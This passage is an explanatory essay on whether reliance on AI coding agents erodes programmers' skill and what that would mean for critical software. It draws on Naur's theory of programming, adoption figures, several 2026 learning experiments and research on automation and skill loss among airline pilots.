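# Will reliance on AI code generation erode programming skill, and what would that mean for critical software?

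## The worry about losing programming skill, and what it claims

AI code generation is the use of language models to write program code. A model may complete a line as a programmer types, answer a request in a chat window, or work as a coding agent, which edits files, runs programs and corrects its own errors over many steps while a person mainly instructs and reviews. Agents became common only in 2025, and by the middle of 2026 most professional programmers were using one every week. This change has revived an old worry that if machines write the code, fewer people may learn to write it themselves, and a society could end up with too few people who understand the programs that run its banks, power grids, telephone networks and government offices.

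People usually tell this as one story, but it contains four separate claims:

1. People who program through AI learn less, and experts who stop practising lose skill.
2. Fewer people do the junior work that turns beginners into experts.
3. Knowledge lost in this way is slow and costly to rebuild from documents.
4. Critical software will still need human understanding that AI cannot supply when it matters.

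Trouble for critical software follows only if all four claims hold. If programmers got worse but AI could find the fault in a power grid's control software as well as the lost experts could have, the grid would keep running, and the loss would resemble the loss of mental arithmetic after the pocket calculator. If employers kept hiring beginners and training them properly, new experts would replace those whose skills had faded. And if a competent newcomer could learn an abandoned system from its manuals in a few weeks, an employer could let the knowledge lapse and hire someone to relearn it when needed.

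The claim about learning and practice covers two kinds of loss. In deskilling, a trained person gets worse at a task after handing it to a machine. In never-skilling, a learner fails to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. Researchers can detect deskilling by testing the same people before and after they adopt a tool, but to detect never-skilling they need a comparison group that learned without the tool. A deskilled expert may notice the skill fading, whereas never-skilling can stay hidden while an older generation is still at work to cover for it.

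### What a programmer knows

Programming involves several skills, as a program that pays interest on savings accounts shows. Writing it means turning the bank's rule into exact instructions, including what to do on 29 February. Reading it means working out what someone else's code does in such a case. When customers report balances a penny out, debugging means testing one possible cause after another until the programmer finds the faulty line among several thousand. Design means deciding beforehand how to divide the program, so that next year's rule change affects one place instead of forty. It also helps to know how the computer works. Computers store the number 0.1 only approximately when a program uses ordinary binary fractions, and a programmer who does not know this may hunt for the missing penny for a long time.

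In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The grief when AI writes most of the code*, an experienced engineer recalls that learning to write, read and debug code took years of practice, with help from other developers, books and blogs, and now expects AI to write most shipped code. Programmers who work with an AI agent still use their design skills to give instructions and their reading skills to check the result, but the agent does the writing and much of the debugging. Whether experts lose skill therefore depends partly on whether they can still read code well after they stop writing it.

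All of this serves code comprehension, the ability to say what a piece of code does, why its builders made it that way and what a change to it would do. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave the classic account of this understanding in a 1984 lecture, published as *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that programming produces, above all, a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom having a theory of an activity means being able to do it, explain it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program know what each part corresponds to in the world and can justify it. When somebody wants a change, they see how it resembles something the program already does, and so where it belongs.

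Naur's main case concerns a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a machine can run. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group set out to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group had the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design and the right to ask the first group for advice. Even so, in several major cases they proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's structure, overlooking facilities that the documentation discussed at length. The first group spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers then took over the new compiler without the first group's help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

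He also describes a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The producer's programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time since its design. They relied on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites had full documentation and guidance, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the producer's programmers solved easily.

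Two stories from Naur's own experience and acquaintance are weak evidence, and he did not count the newcomers who managed well with documents alone. The compiler story also only partly supports his argument, since the newcomers did deliver their compiler and their successors went on modifying it for years. The program became disordered but kept working, as Naur expected. He called a program dead once the team holding its theory has dissolved, but noted that a dead program may go on running and giving useful results, so its death becomes apparent only when someone needs a change that nobody can make intelligently.

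Peter Naur wrote that rebuilding a program's theory, meaning its programmers' understanding of it, from documents alone was "strictly impossible". He then softened this claim, saying that new programmers will nearly always have some contact with the old knowledge, but that revival is at best costly and may produce a theory that does not match the program text. He thought a new team would do better to discard the text and solve the problem afresh, probably at no greater cost. The argument about critical software depends only on the softer claim, but his advice to start again is of little help for a payment system or a telephone exchange, which cannot stop while a team does so.

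Naur also argued that newcomers acquire the theory of a program by working closely with people who have it, much as a music student learns by playing under a teacher. This knowledge is tacit, meaning that it is hard to write down and is learned through practice or close contact. Beginners' tasks are therefore also their training, and if agents take over those tasks, beginners lose that training unless employers replace it.

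Naur thought the theory of a program could never be written down as rules because it rests on seeing similarities, as people do with faces, tunes and the taste of wine, and nobody can state the criteria for those. If he is right, neither documents nor programs built from explicit rules can hold the theory. Language models do not work from such rules, and software now recognises faces very well, so his argument leaves open whether a model could come to hold it.

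### From the processor to the shop counter

Software is built in layers on top of hardware. The processor carries out very simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or copying one from memory. Machine code is the numerical form of those instructions, and assembly language is a human-readable form. Firmware, the small programs built into a device, starts the hardware and controls its parts. An operating system divides the processor, memory and network connection among running programs. Compilers translate programming languages into machine code, databases keep records safe through a crash, network protocols define the format of messages between computers, and cryptographic libraries handle encryption. Engineers call these shared layers foundational software because other programs depend on them. Applications, the part a customer sees, run on top of these layers.

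Buying a coffee by tapping a card uses every layer. The card's chip is a tiny computer that runs its own program and uses a secret key to compute a one-time code for the purchase. Firmware in the shop's terminal reads the chip over a short-range radio link and passes the data to a payment application running on the terminal's operating system. The application puts the amount, card number and code into a standard-format message. A cryptographic library encrypts the message, and the operating system's network software sends it to the company that handles the shop's payments. That company forwards it to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, whose software identifies the bank that issued the card. The bank's authorisation program checks the one-time code, looks up the account in a database and estimates the risk of fraud. Some banks do this on mainframes, with programs that are decades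 old. The approval travels back along the same path, usually within a couple of seconds, and the money moves later, when the banks settle up.

Nobody understands that whole path in detail, and nobody needs to as long as someone understands each part. But bugs in some parts have wider effects than bugs in others. A bug in one terminal's application affects the shops that use that terminal, while a bug in a widely used cryptographic library can affect shops, banks and hospitals on the same day.

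Critical software infrastructure is software whose failure would interrupt essential services such as power, payments, telecommunications, transport, health care or government. It only partly overlaps with foundational software, which other programs depend on. A hospital's records system is critical even if no other program depends on it. A video game is built on its engine, which makes the engine foundational, but no essential service would stop if the engine failed.

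### How much of the code AI writes

No one has measured AI's share of all new code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out that the published figures cover different work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in April 2026 that 75% of the company's new code is generated by AI and then approved by engineers. The share was 50% the previous autumn and, according to The Deep Dive's *75% Of Google’s New Code Now AI-Generated*, a little over a quarter in October 2024. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026 at Anthropic, the company that makes it, up from low single digits in February 2025.

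Companies that sell AI have a reason to like such numbers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined an earlier and higher claim by Anthropic's chief executive in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and judged it probably false in any straightforward sense. It advised against trusting offhand statements of this kind, but still thought the share of merged lines was worth tracking because it is easier to measure than the total gain in speed.

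Surveys also cover developers outside the AI companies. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers around the world between May and July 2026. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers estimated that, on average, agents had written about 47% of their work code in the previous month without their help, while they had written 38% with some AI help and 27% by hand. The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents chose ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. Individual answers varied widely, with one developer in five writing nothing without AI and nearly a quarter still writing most of their code by hand.

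About a quarter of senior developers had agents write more than 80% of their code, a larger share than among juniors, who leaned towards writing code with AI assistance. If heavy use of agents erodes skill, whether experts lose it is at least as pressing a question as whether beginners ever gain it.

Records of code changes are consistent with the surveys. On GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, programmers propose changes through "pull requests", which a reviewer accepts, amends or rejects. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports from GitHub's yearly review, *Octoverse* (2026), that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. The figure counts proposals, not lines of code, and GitHub treats it as a minimum because it can count only the agents it detects.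 Usually, a developer describes the wanted result in plain language, the agent drafts the change, and a person reviews it.

That leaves review as the main stage at which a person understands the code, and reviewers are under strain. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used 300 million work records from 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents made coding more productive, but much of the gain never reached finished software because reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

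AI coding has spread more slowly in the lower layers of software. Developers who work mainly in C and C++, the languages of most operating systems and much other foundational software, wrote 38% of their code by hand on average, the highest figure JetBrains found for any main language. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) examined a million repositories that the Open Source Security Foundation classes as critical. Agents were named co-authors of 2% of pull requests there in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026. That share rose fivefold in seven months but is still lower than on GitHub as a whole, though the comparison is rough because co-author labels and detected first drafts are different measures. Many of these codebases have one or two maintainers, who now have more proposed code to check by hand than ever.

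### The worry before and after AI tools

Jonathan Blow, an American game developer, made much the same argument before any of these tools existed, in a May 2019 talk in Moscow (Blow, 2021, *Transcript of Preventing the collapse of civilization*). He argued that technology decays unless each generation works to hand it on, with examples ranging from Roman glass to microchips that failed after graduates replaced veteran designers. In software, he said, ever faster hardware hides the decay. Over the decades programmers moved from machine code to assembly language and then to languages further from the machine, and each step saved effort. Blow conceded that writing assembly today would be a waste of time, but he complained that programmers count the effort saved and ignore the ability lost: "I no longer am able to program in assembly".

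His best example comes from his own trade. Most small studios now build games on a ready-made engine such as Unity or Unreal, and beginners learn by writing short scripts that plug into it. The companies behind those engines had hired people who learned the craft at studios that built their own. Blow asked where these companies will find staff once hardly anyone else builds engines. At first nobody would be able to build a competing engine, and later perhaps nobody would be able to maintain the ones everyone uses. He added that an engineer may understand a very complicated system and still fail to pass on everything they know, so the complexity a society can sustain over time is less than its best engineers can manage today.

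This account of how a hiring pool shrinks is stronger than his evidence that software is already in decline, though the staffing trouble at the engine makers was a forecast. As evidence of decline, he collected a couple of days' worth of bugs, with no count from an earlier decade for comparison. He also judged programmers' productivity by dividing the visible yearly changes to Facebook and Twitter by the number of engineers, which leaves out the work users never see.

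The 2026 version of the worry is called "comprehension debt", after "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that create more work later. In *The rise of "comprehension debt" in the age of AI coding*, Bailey (2026) argues that AI speeds up output while eroding developers' understanding. The young programmers Blow described had lost touch with the machine but still wrote their own scripts. The newer worry extends to those scripts. In *Build to Last* (2025), a programmer who runs a company describes feeling commercial pressure to give up on craftsmanship, with investors passing on stories of founders who produce 10,000 lines of code a day. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system that many programming languages now rely on, shares the concern.

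None of this shows that AI will fall short when critical software fails. Amy Ko, a professor at the University of Washington, comes closer to that claim in *The End of the Coder?* She finds no evidence that agents can devise good plans without expert human review and well-designed architectures. But she was describing the agents of that time, and they have improved quickly since.

Sceptics reply that compilers ended most assembly programming without disaster. They add that AI will spread the ability to make software much as the printing press spread writing. Fortune (2026) reports this comparison from Boris Cherny, the creator of the coding agent Claude Code, who expects a world in which "everyone codes". Sceptics also argue that AI will read, explain and repair the code that people no longer understand, so a shortage of human experts need never affect the services that depend on that code.

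## Experiments on programmers who work with AI

The claim about learning is the easiest of the four to test. Researchers give a random half of their participants an AI tool for a programming task, then test everyone without it. They need the unaided test because good work done with a tool may owe little to the person's own skill. *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025) had one group of students use ChatGPT for an assignment on functions while another group worked without it. The groups then swapped for an assignment on structures, which bundle related data together. Each time, the group with ChatGPT scored higher, and the students who had used it first showed no visible advantage on the second assignment. The assignments covered different topics, so this does not prove that the first group learned nothing, but the marks alone could not show how much either group had learned.

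Three experiments from 2026 tested what people knew once the tool was gone.

### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a library for the programming language Python. Libraries are collections of ready-made code, and programmers have to learn new ones throughout their careers. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program works on other tasks while it waits for one to finish, such as fetching a record over a network. All the participants had used Python for more than a year and wrote it at least weekly. None had used Trio, though 38 had used Python's standard library for asynchronous programming.

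After a short warm-up, participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed a line every second while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. All participants had instructions, worked examples and web search. Half also had a chat assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could see their code and would write the full solution to either task on request. The researchers told participants to work as fast as they could and warned them that a quiz would follow.

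The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points, and nobody could use AI for it. Some questions covered what a passage of code does, some covered why it fails, and others covered Trio's concepts, such as what happens to a parent task when one of its child tasks hits an uncaught error. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code, because anyone can look up forgotten syntax. They registered the marking scheme before running the experiment, so they could not pick one to suit the data.

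Anthropic, where Tamkin works and Shen held a research fellowship, published its own account of the results. It gives average scores of 50% for the group with AI and 67% for the group without, and describes the AI group as scoring "17% lower". The difference is 17 percentage points, which means the AI group scored about a quarter lower in relative terms. Shen and Tamkin also report the raw difference, 4.15 points out of 27, or just over 15 percentage points. A chart in Anthropic's post fits the smaller figure, with averages of about 50% and 65%. Neither account explains the mismatch, so the gap is somewhere between 15 and 17 percentage points.

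The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant without AI did better than about three quarters of those who had it. With 26 people in each group the estimate is imprecise, and a standard approximation gives a plausible range of roughly 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in a hundred experiments.

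The AI group was only slightly faster, averaging about 23 minutes against 25 for the group without AI, and that difference could easily be due to chance. But all 26 participants with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time on the second.

The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and found a likely reason. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Many errors were mistakes in variable names, which teach little. Others occurred because the programmer had not told Python to wait for a job to finish, and fixing those required understanding the ideas that the quiz tested. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the data, so it remains a good guess.

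Anthropic's post describes the participants as "mostly junior" software engineers. Yet 29 of the 52 reported seven or more years of coding, and only four reported three years or fewer. People can code for years without being senior at work, but these participants were not beginners at programming. The group without AI also scored higher at every level of experience. The experiment is therefore evidence about experienced programmers learning something new, and only weak evidence about novices learning to program.

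InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reports the writer Tom Smykowski's objection that the experiment shows how AI affects learning unfamiliar things, not how it affects programmers in general. He is right about the scope, because a participant who scored 50% on the Trio quiz had not forgotten anything they already knew. But programmers have to keep learning new libraries, languages and systems, and one who learns each half as well as before would eventually know much less than their predecessors. A one-hour experiment with one library cannot show whether that happens.

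The conditions may also have discouraged learning. Each participant received a flat 150 dollars, worked under time pressure and had no reason to expect to use Trio again. An engineer whose job depends on a library will probably return to it and may then learn what they skipped at first. Shen and Tamkin suspect that a coding agent would have harmed learning more than their chat assistant did, because it leaves people even less to do.

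### Six ways of using the assistant

Individual results varied very widely around the 50% average. Shen and Tamkin used the recordings to sort 24 of the 26 people in the AI group into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | What the person did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | Asked for all the code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
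| Iterative AI debugging | Kept asking the AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the code written, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

Weighted by group size, the twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 33%. The twelve in the bottom three averaged about 69%, level with the participants who had no AI, and finished in about the same time. So the entire loss in learning came from half of the AI group.

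The four people who used AI for iterative debugging were slower than the average participant without AI and learned the least of anyone. People who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it. Several participants regretted their approach afterwards. One wrote that they had become "lazy" and read the introduction to Trio less closely than they otherwise would have.

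The experiment did not assign participants to the patterns in the table, so the table does not show which pattern a programmer should adopt. People who ask about concepts may already be more curious or better programmers, and might have scored well however they used the tool. Groups of two, three or four people can also have a high or low average by chance. Anthropic acknowledges that the analysis does not establish a causal link between a pattern and its score. To find out whether asking only conceptual questions protects learning, researchers would have to randomly assign some participants to do so.

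### Understanding a program that an agent wrote

Someone who asks an agent for a website may not want to learn web programming, but may still need to understand the site when something goes wrong. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of understanding in *(Im)Paired Programming*. It is close to what Naur meant by having the theory of a program. Their participants were 54 computer science students at two American colleges, who had been coding for about five years on average.

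The students had 50 minutes to build a web game called "zic-zac-zoe", a version of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board where each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two tools, both running on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files directly and showed each change for the student to accept or reject. The other was a chatbot that could not see the files. It refused to write the game's logic and offered only generic snippets a few lines long, so its users had to write or adapt nearly everything themselves. The researchers did not include a group without AI, partly because people in such groups so often use ChatGPT anyway.

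Agent users finished faster and met more of the game's requirements. Each student then answered 12 questions about their own code, which a language model had tailored to their submission. They could not look at their files, and nobody had told them beforehand about the questions.

| Question about the student's own code | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these functions and page elements does it contain? | 70% | 79% |
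| Which of these two equivalent passages is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this passage for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

The biggest gap is the least informative, because a student can remember a passage they typed a few minutes ago without understanding it. The agent users barely recognised their own program, scoring 59% when guessing between two equivalent passages would score 50%. The question about purpose is better evidence, and the agent group was well behind on that too. The last question, which asked students to predict the effect of a change, is closest to a maintainer's daily work, and the two groups did equally well on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understand how their site behaves even though they do not know its code.

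The students then had 20 minutes to extend their own game, this time all using only the restricted chatbot. They had to add a rule that a player wins by taking all four corners, colour the two players' symbols, and build a reset button. The agent users scored slightly higher than the chatbot users, though they would be expected to struggle if they understood their code less well. After an adjustment for earlier knowledge, the difference was about four percentage points, well within the range of chance.

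Agent users kept up because they started from better programs. Many chatbot users had handed in games with parts missing, and they lost marks for this twice. A game with no working code for detecting a win, for instance, automatically lost the points for the new four-corner rule, however well the student understood the rest. When Balepur and colleagues control for how complete the first version was, in effect comparing students who started from equally good games, the agent users do worse. In a further analysis, they break down the difference between the groups. The agent's better starting code raised scores on the extension by about 18 percentage points, and the weaker comprehension that came with it lowered them by about 20. A small remainder, which chance could explain, brings the total back to the agent users' four-point lead.

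That adjustment is open to doubt. If two students each hand in a perfect game, one using the agent and the other writing most of it by hand, the second is probably the better programmer, regardless of how either tool affected them. Matching students on their first result therefore compares strong chatbot users with ordinary agent users, which may explain some of the reversal. The researchers also adjusted for a 12-question test of web programming that everyone took at the start, which should remove only part of the bias. The unadjusted result is safer to rely on, and it shows that after about an hour, students who had used an agent could make small changes to their program about as well as students who had written their own.

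In the same experiment, chatbot users who knew more web programming built better games. Among agent users, prior knowledge made no difference to game quality, but it still predicted who understood the game. A teacher or employer therefore could not have identified the stronger programmers among the agent users from their games alone.

Habits seem to matter here as they did with Trio, but again people chose their own habits, so the habits may not have caused the difference in scores. Six students who accepted the agent's changes without looking averaged 62% on the comprehension questions. Seven who approved changes file by file averaged 78%, though they had also done better on the opening test, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average of about 84%. Professional programmers now depend so heavily on review that this result is worth testing in a larger study. However, the students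 were reviewing a small game for an exercise, and an engineer responsible for a payment system may read more carefully.

### What students remember two days later

Both of those experiments ended on the day they began. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, followed their participants for another 48 hours. They analysed 55 computer science students at the University of New South Wales, nearly all with a year or less of experience in C. Each student had 30 minutes to fill in the blanks in three short C programs of rising difficulty, much like homework. Twenty-nine students could use ChatGPT, and the other 26 could use Google with its AI features switched off.

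The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programs, against 69% for the others. Immediately afterwards, without seeing their code, everyone answered ten open questions about general programming ideas and details of the solutions they had just submitted. Three markers graded the answers without knowing which group each student was in. The ChatGPT group scored 41% and the others 53%. Two days later, the groups scored 39% and 52% respectively on the same questions.

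The two groups therefore forgot at the same rate. The gap between them was already there when the students stopped work, because those who used ChatGPT had learned less. This is the pattern we would expect from never-skilling, though on a tiny scale. Two days is a short wait, and the students saw identical questions both times. The first quiz may have refreshed their memory for the second and made both groups look better at remembering than they were.

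Remembering the particular solutions helped on the quiz. For one question, students had to write down a line of the code they had submitted. Right after the task, 85% of the Google group did so accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. Two days later, 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users could not recall any line, compared with one of the 26 others. Students who pasted in a solution may hardly have read it, so the question partly measured what they had looked at. The researchers did not ask anyone to write a new C program unaided, which would have directly tested whether the ChatGPT users had become weaker programmers.

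The ChatGPT group may have remembered less because they thought less, or simply because they spent less time with the material. They took about 16 minutes on the three programs, while the others took about 24, and three ChatGPT users finished the hardest one in under a minute. Bergh and Vassar declined to adjust for time, arguing that the tool itself had caused the difference. That makes sense for measuring ChatGPT's effect on homework, but any remedy depends on why the students remembered less. Students who spent the spare eight minutes on another exercise might catch up if lost time is the cause, but more exercises done the same way would not help if the cause is cognitive offloading, which means letting a tool do mental work that one would otherwise do oneself.

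There are some signs of offloading. Both groups reported that the programs were getting harder, but the ChatGPT group's reported effort rose less. As with Trio, people used the tool in very different ways. Of the 29 students, 15 pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the answer, while 14 wrote their own code and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. Bergh and Vassar do not report separate scores for these two kinds of user, so it is unclear whether the students who wrote their own code lost anything. One student used ChatGPT as a tutor, asking it to reply only with questions and hints, but got stuck and never reached the third program.

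### Studies that found no lasting harm

An older experiment suggests the opposite. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) taught Python to 69 children aged 10 to 17 who had never written code in a text-based language. The children attended ten sessions of about 90 minutes over three weeks. Half of them could use Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI that solved 41 of the course's 45 tasks unaided. While they had access to it, they scored 80% on writing programs, compared with 44% for the other half.

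On a test without Codex the day after the training ended, the two groups did about equally well, scoring 61% and 63% on writing code. A week later the Codex group led by 59% to 50% on writing code and by 48% to 35% on modifying it, though chance could account for both leads. Children who had scored in the top half on a test of basic concepts before the course gained the most. Among them, Codex users scored 86% on writing code a week later, against 63% for similar children who had learned without it. In the bottom half, there was no difference between the groups.

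When these children used Codex, they submitted its code unchanged about half the time, but the design of the course probably protected them. After every task in which they could generate code, they had to modify the resulting program by hand, and instructors sent back wrong answers with comments. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that the children may have learned during those hand-written steps. The children also had little chance to start delegating everything to Codex, because they had to do every second task by hand.

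The broadest evidence comes from *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026). Its analysis of learning pools ten studies with 1,069 participants, giving more weight to the more precise studies. The studies, mostly of school and university courses, compared exam scores after teaching with and without AI. Students who had AI scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, a difference too small to rule out chance.

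The exam rules explain much of the variation. In the three studies that let students keep their AI during the exam, those students did better by 0.76 standard deviations. In the seven that took it away, the difference was negligible, at minus 0.06, with a plausible range from minus 0.36 to plus 0.24. On average, having AI during a course did not improve students' programming skill or clearly harm it.

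The 2026 experiments found losses of about 0.7 standard deviations, well outside that range. The meta-analysis does not include them because its search ended in December 2025. Part of the difference comes from what each test covered. The Trio quiz and the C recall questions tested the material the AI had just handled, whereas a course exam covers weeks of lectures, exercises and revision, so a student who let ChatGPT do one exercise can still learn the topic from another. Students in the courses also had a strong reason to learn, because they knew an exam was coming.

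Weak studies may also account for some of it. Only four of the ten studies were true experiments. In the rest, the classes with and without AI may have differed from the start. Maier and colleagues rated six of the eleven results as having a high or critical risk of bias, and none as having a low one. They also note that most studies did not check how much AI anyone used. If students in the classes without AI used ChatGPT at home, any harm would have affected both groups and not shown up in the comparison.

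Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues (2026), in *It's Complicated*, studied an online web development course in which AI gave written hints on failed submissions. Students who had already received hints in one part of the course were less likely to solve that part's final-project exercises. This doesn't show that the hints made students dependent, because hinted and unhinted students also differed on project steps they had begun before receiving any hint, a difference the hints cannot have caused. Students who are already struggling probably get more hints, so Mihaylova and colleagues make no causal claim.

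### From one session to a career

In the 2026 experiments, which used sessions of an hour or two, many people learned less from a task when AI did the work. The effect was strongest in people who handed over the whole job. Never-skilling happens over years, though, and small losses on each task lead to it only if nothing makes up for them. The children who learned with Codex made up for them by doing every other task by hand. A junior programmer whose employer wants an agent to do everything may never get that practice, and no experiment has followed learners from their first course into a job. Only three of the studies that Maier and colleagues pooled lasted longer than ten weeks, and one of those allowed AI in the exam.

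These experiments provide no evidence about deskilling because none of them tested experts' skills before and after months of working with AI. Maier and colleagues list the effect on experienced developers among the questions that still need long-term studies.

Such a study would be hard to run now. It would need a group of experts who agree to work without AI for a year or more, and most professional developers already use coding agents every week. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants told to work without AI for a single paid session used it anyway. After stricter warnings about a quarter still did, and the researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Engineers whose employer asked them to give up their agents for a year would be far more tempted to break the rule, and their work would be slower. Evidence on what happens to experts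 has to come from professions that handed part of their work to machines much earlier.

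## Skill loss in flying, medicine and accounting

Airline pilots and some accountants relied on automation for much of their work long before programmers did, and some doctors now share part of theirs with AI. Researchers have observed people in all three professions working without these tools. Much of this research follows an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants where a human operator monitors an automatic control system.

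Designers, she argued, automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over demands more skill than normal operation because something has gone wrong, yet automation has removed the normal operation in which the operator would have practised. When experienced operators move a plant to a new setting, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, while beginners make it swing around the target. After a long time spent watching, a former expert may handle the plant like a beginner, and cannot easily tell whether the fault or their own clumsy corrections are causing the swings.

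Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need a current picture of what the plant is doing. Those who run a plant by hand may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form one, but an operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. Monitoring doesn't keep the picture up to date either, since even highly motivated people cannot attend for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest spending on training.

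She drew on other people's research and did not measure how much skill operators had lost. Her argument also does not establish which skills decline first, and the best evidence on that comes from pilots.

### Pilots without their automation

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped their flying for four months and then tested them. Hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, held up well, but the pilots had become significantly worse at mental skills such as recalling procedures, keeping track of the remaining steps, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

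Airline pilots fly often but leave much of the work to automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same split among 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew a simulator with and without various automatic systems. An experimenter in the other pilot's seat carried out tasks on request but offered no advice.

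The pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or went so far off course that the indicator needle reached its limit. On arrival, pilots missed 2% of altitude assignments with the autopilot and 10% when flying by hand. They missed 8% of speed assignments with the autopilot, 23% by hand with the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make, and 15% by hand without it. These differences could be due to chance. The clearest weakness was in the missed approach, when a pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. Pilots missed 6% of speed assignments during this maneuver in one manual mode and 38% in the other. The paper's table gives the higher figure for flying without the flight director, but a sentence in its text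 reverses the two.

The pilots did worse at navigation. Normally a flight management computer holds the whole route and follows it point by point. Without it, pilots had to use radio beacons and reset their equipment as they went. All 16 had learned to do this in training, but none had practised it recently. They still knew how to work the equipment, and 15 tuned the beacon and 15 reached it. But four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, seven misjudged the point where they had to break off the landing, three descended below the permitted minimum and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Four pilots read a descent from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to carry it out. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of these errors.

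The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly switching off the system that would have warned of them. Casner and colleagues recorded how many pilots took each step:

| What the pilots did | Altimeter lagged | Heading indicator skewed | All airspeed readings wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
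| Diagnosed the problem | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 75% | 38% | 94% |

Nearly all the pilots noticed each fault, but about a third did not consult the other, working altimeters or heading indicators. In the airspeed failure, all but one pilot followed the false reading until they set off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the controls when the wing is about to lose lift. Half set it off between four and thirteen times. Those who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better than the rest.

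About every two minutes in flight, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task, the flight in general or something unrelated. They were thinking about unrelated things 20% of the time with the navigation computer, compared with 5% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match) and set off the stick shaker more often in the airspeed failure (0.76). Mind wandering was not linked to errors in flying by hand.

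Casner and colleagues infer that pilots lose these mental skills when they stop following what the automation does. But the study had only 16 pilots, so the true navigation correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Inattentive people may also do worse on a demanding test, regardless of how automation has affected their skills. Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so their errors alone cannot prove that they were once better. The case for decline therefore depends mainly on the 1971 experiment, in which the researchers knew that the pilots had been proficient before the break.

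A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), found that hand-flying skills fade too. In it, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand, following radio beams that mark the path to the runway. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying hours or the time since flight school.

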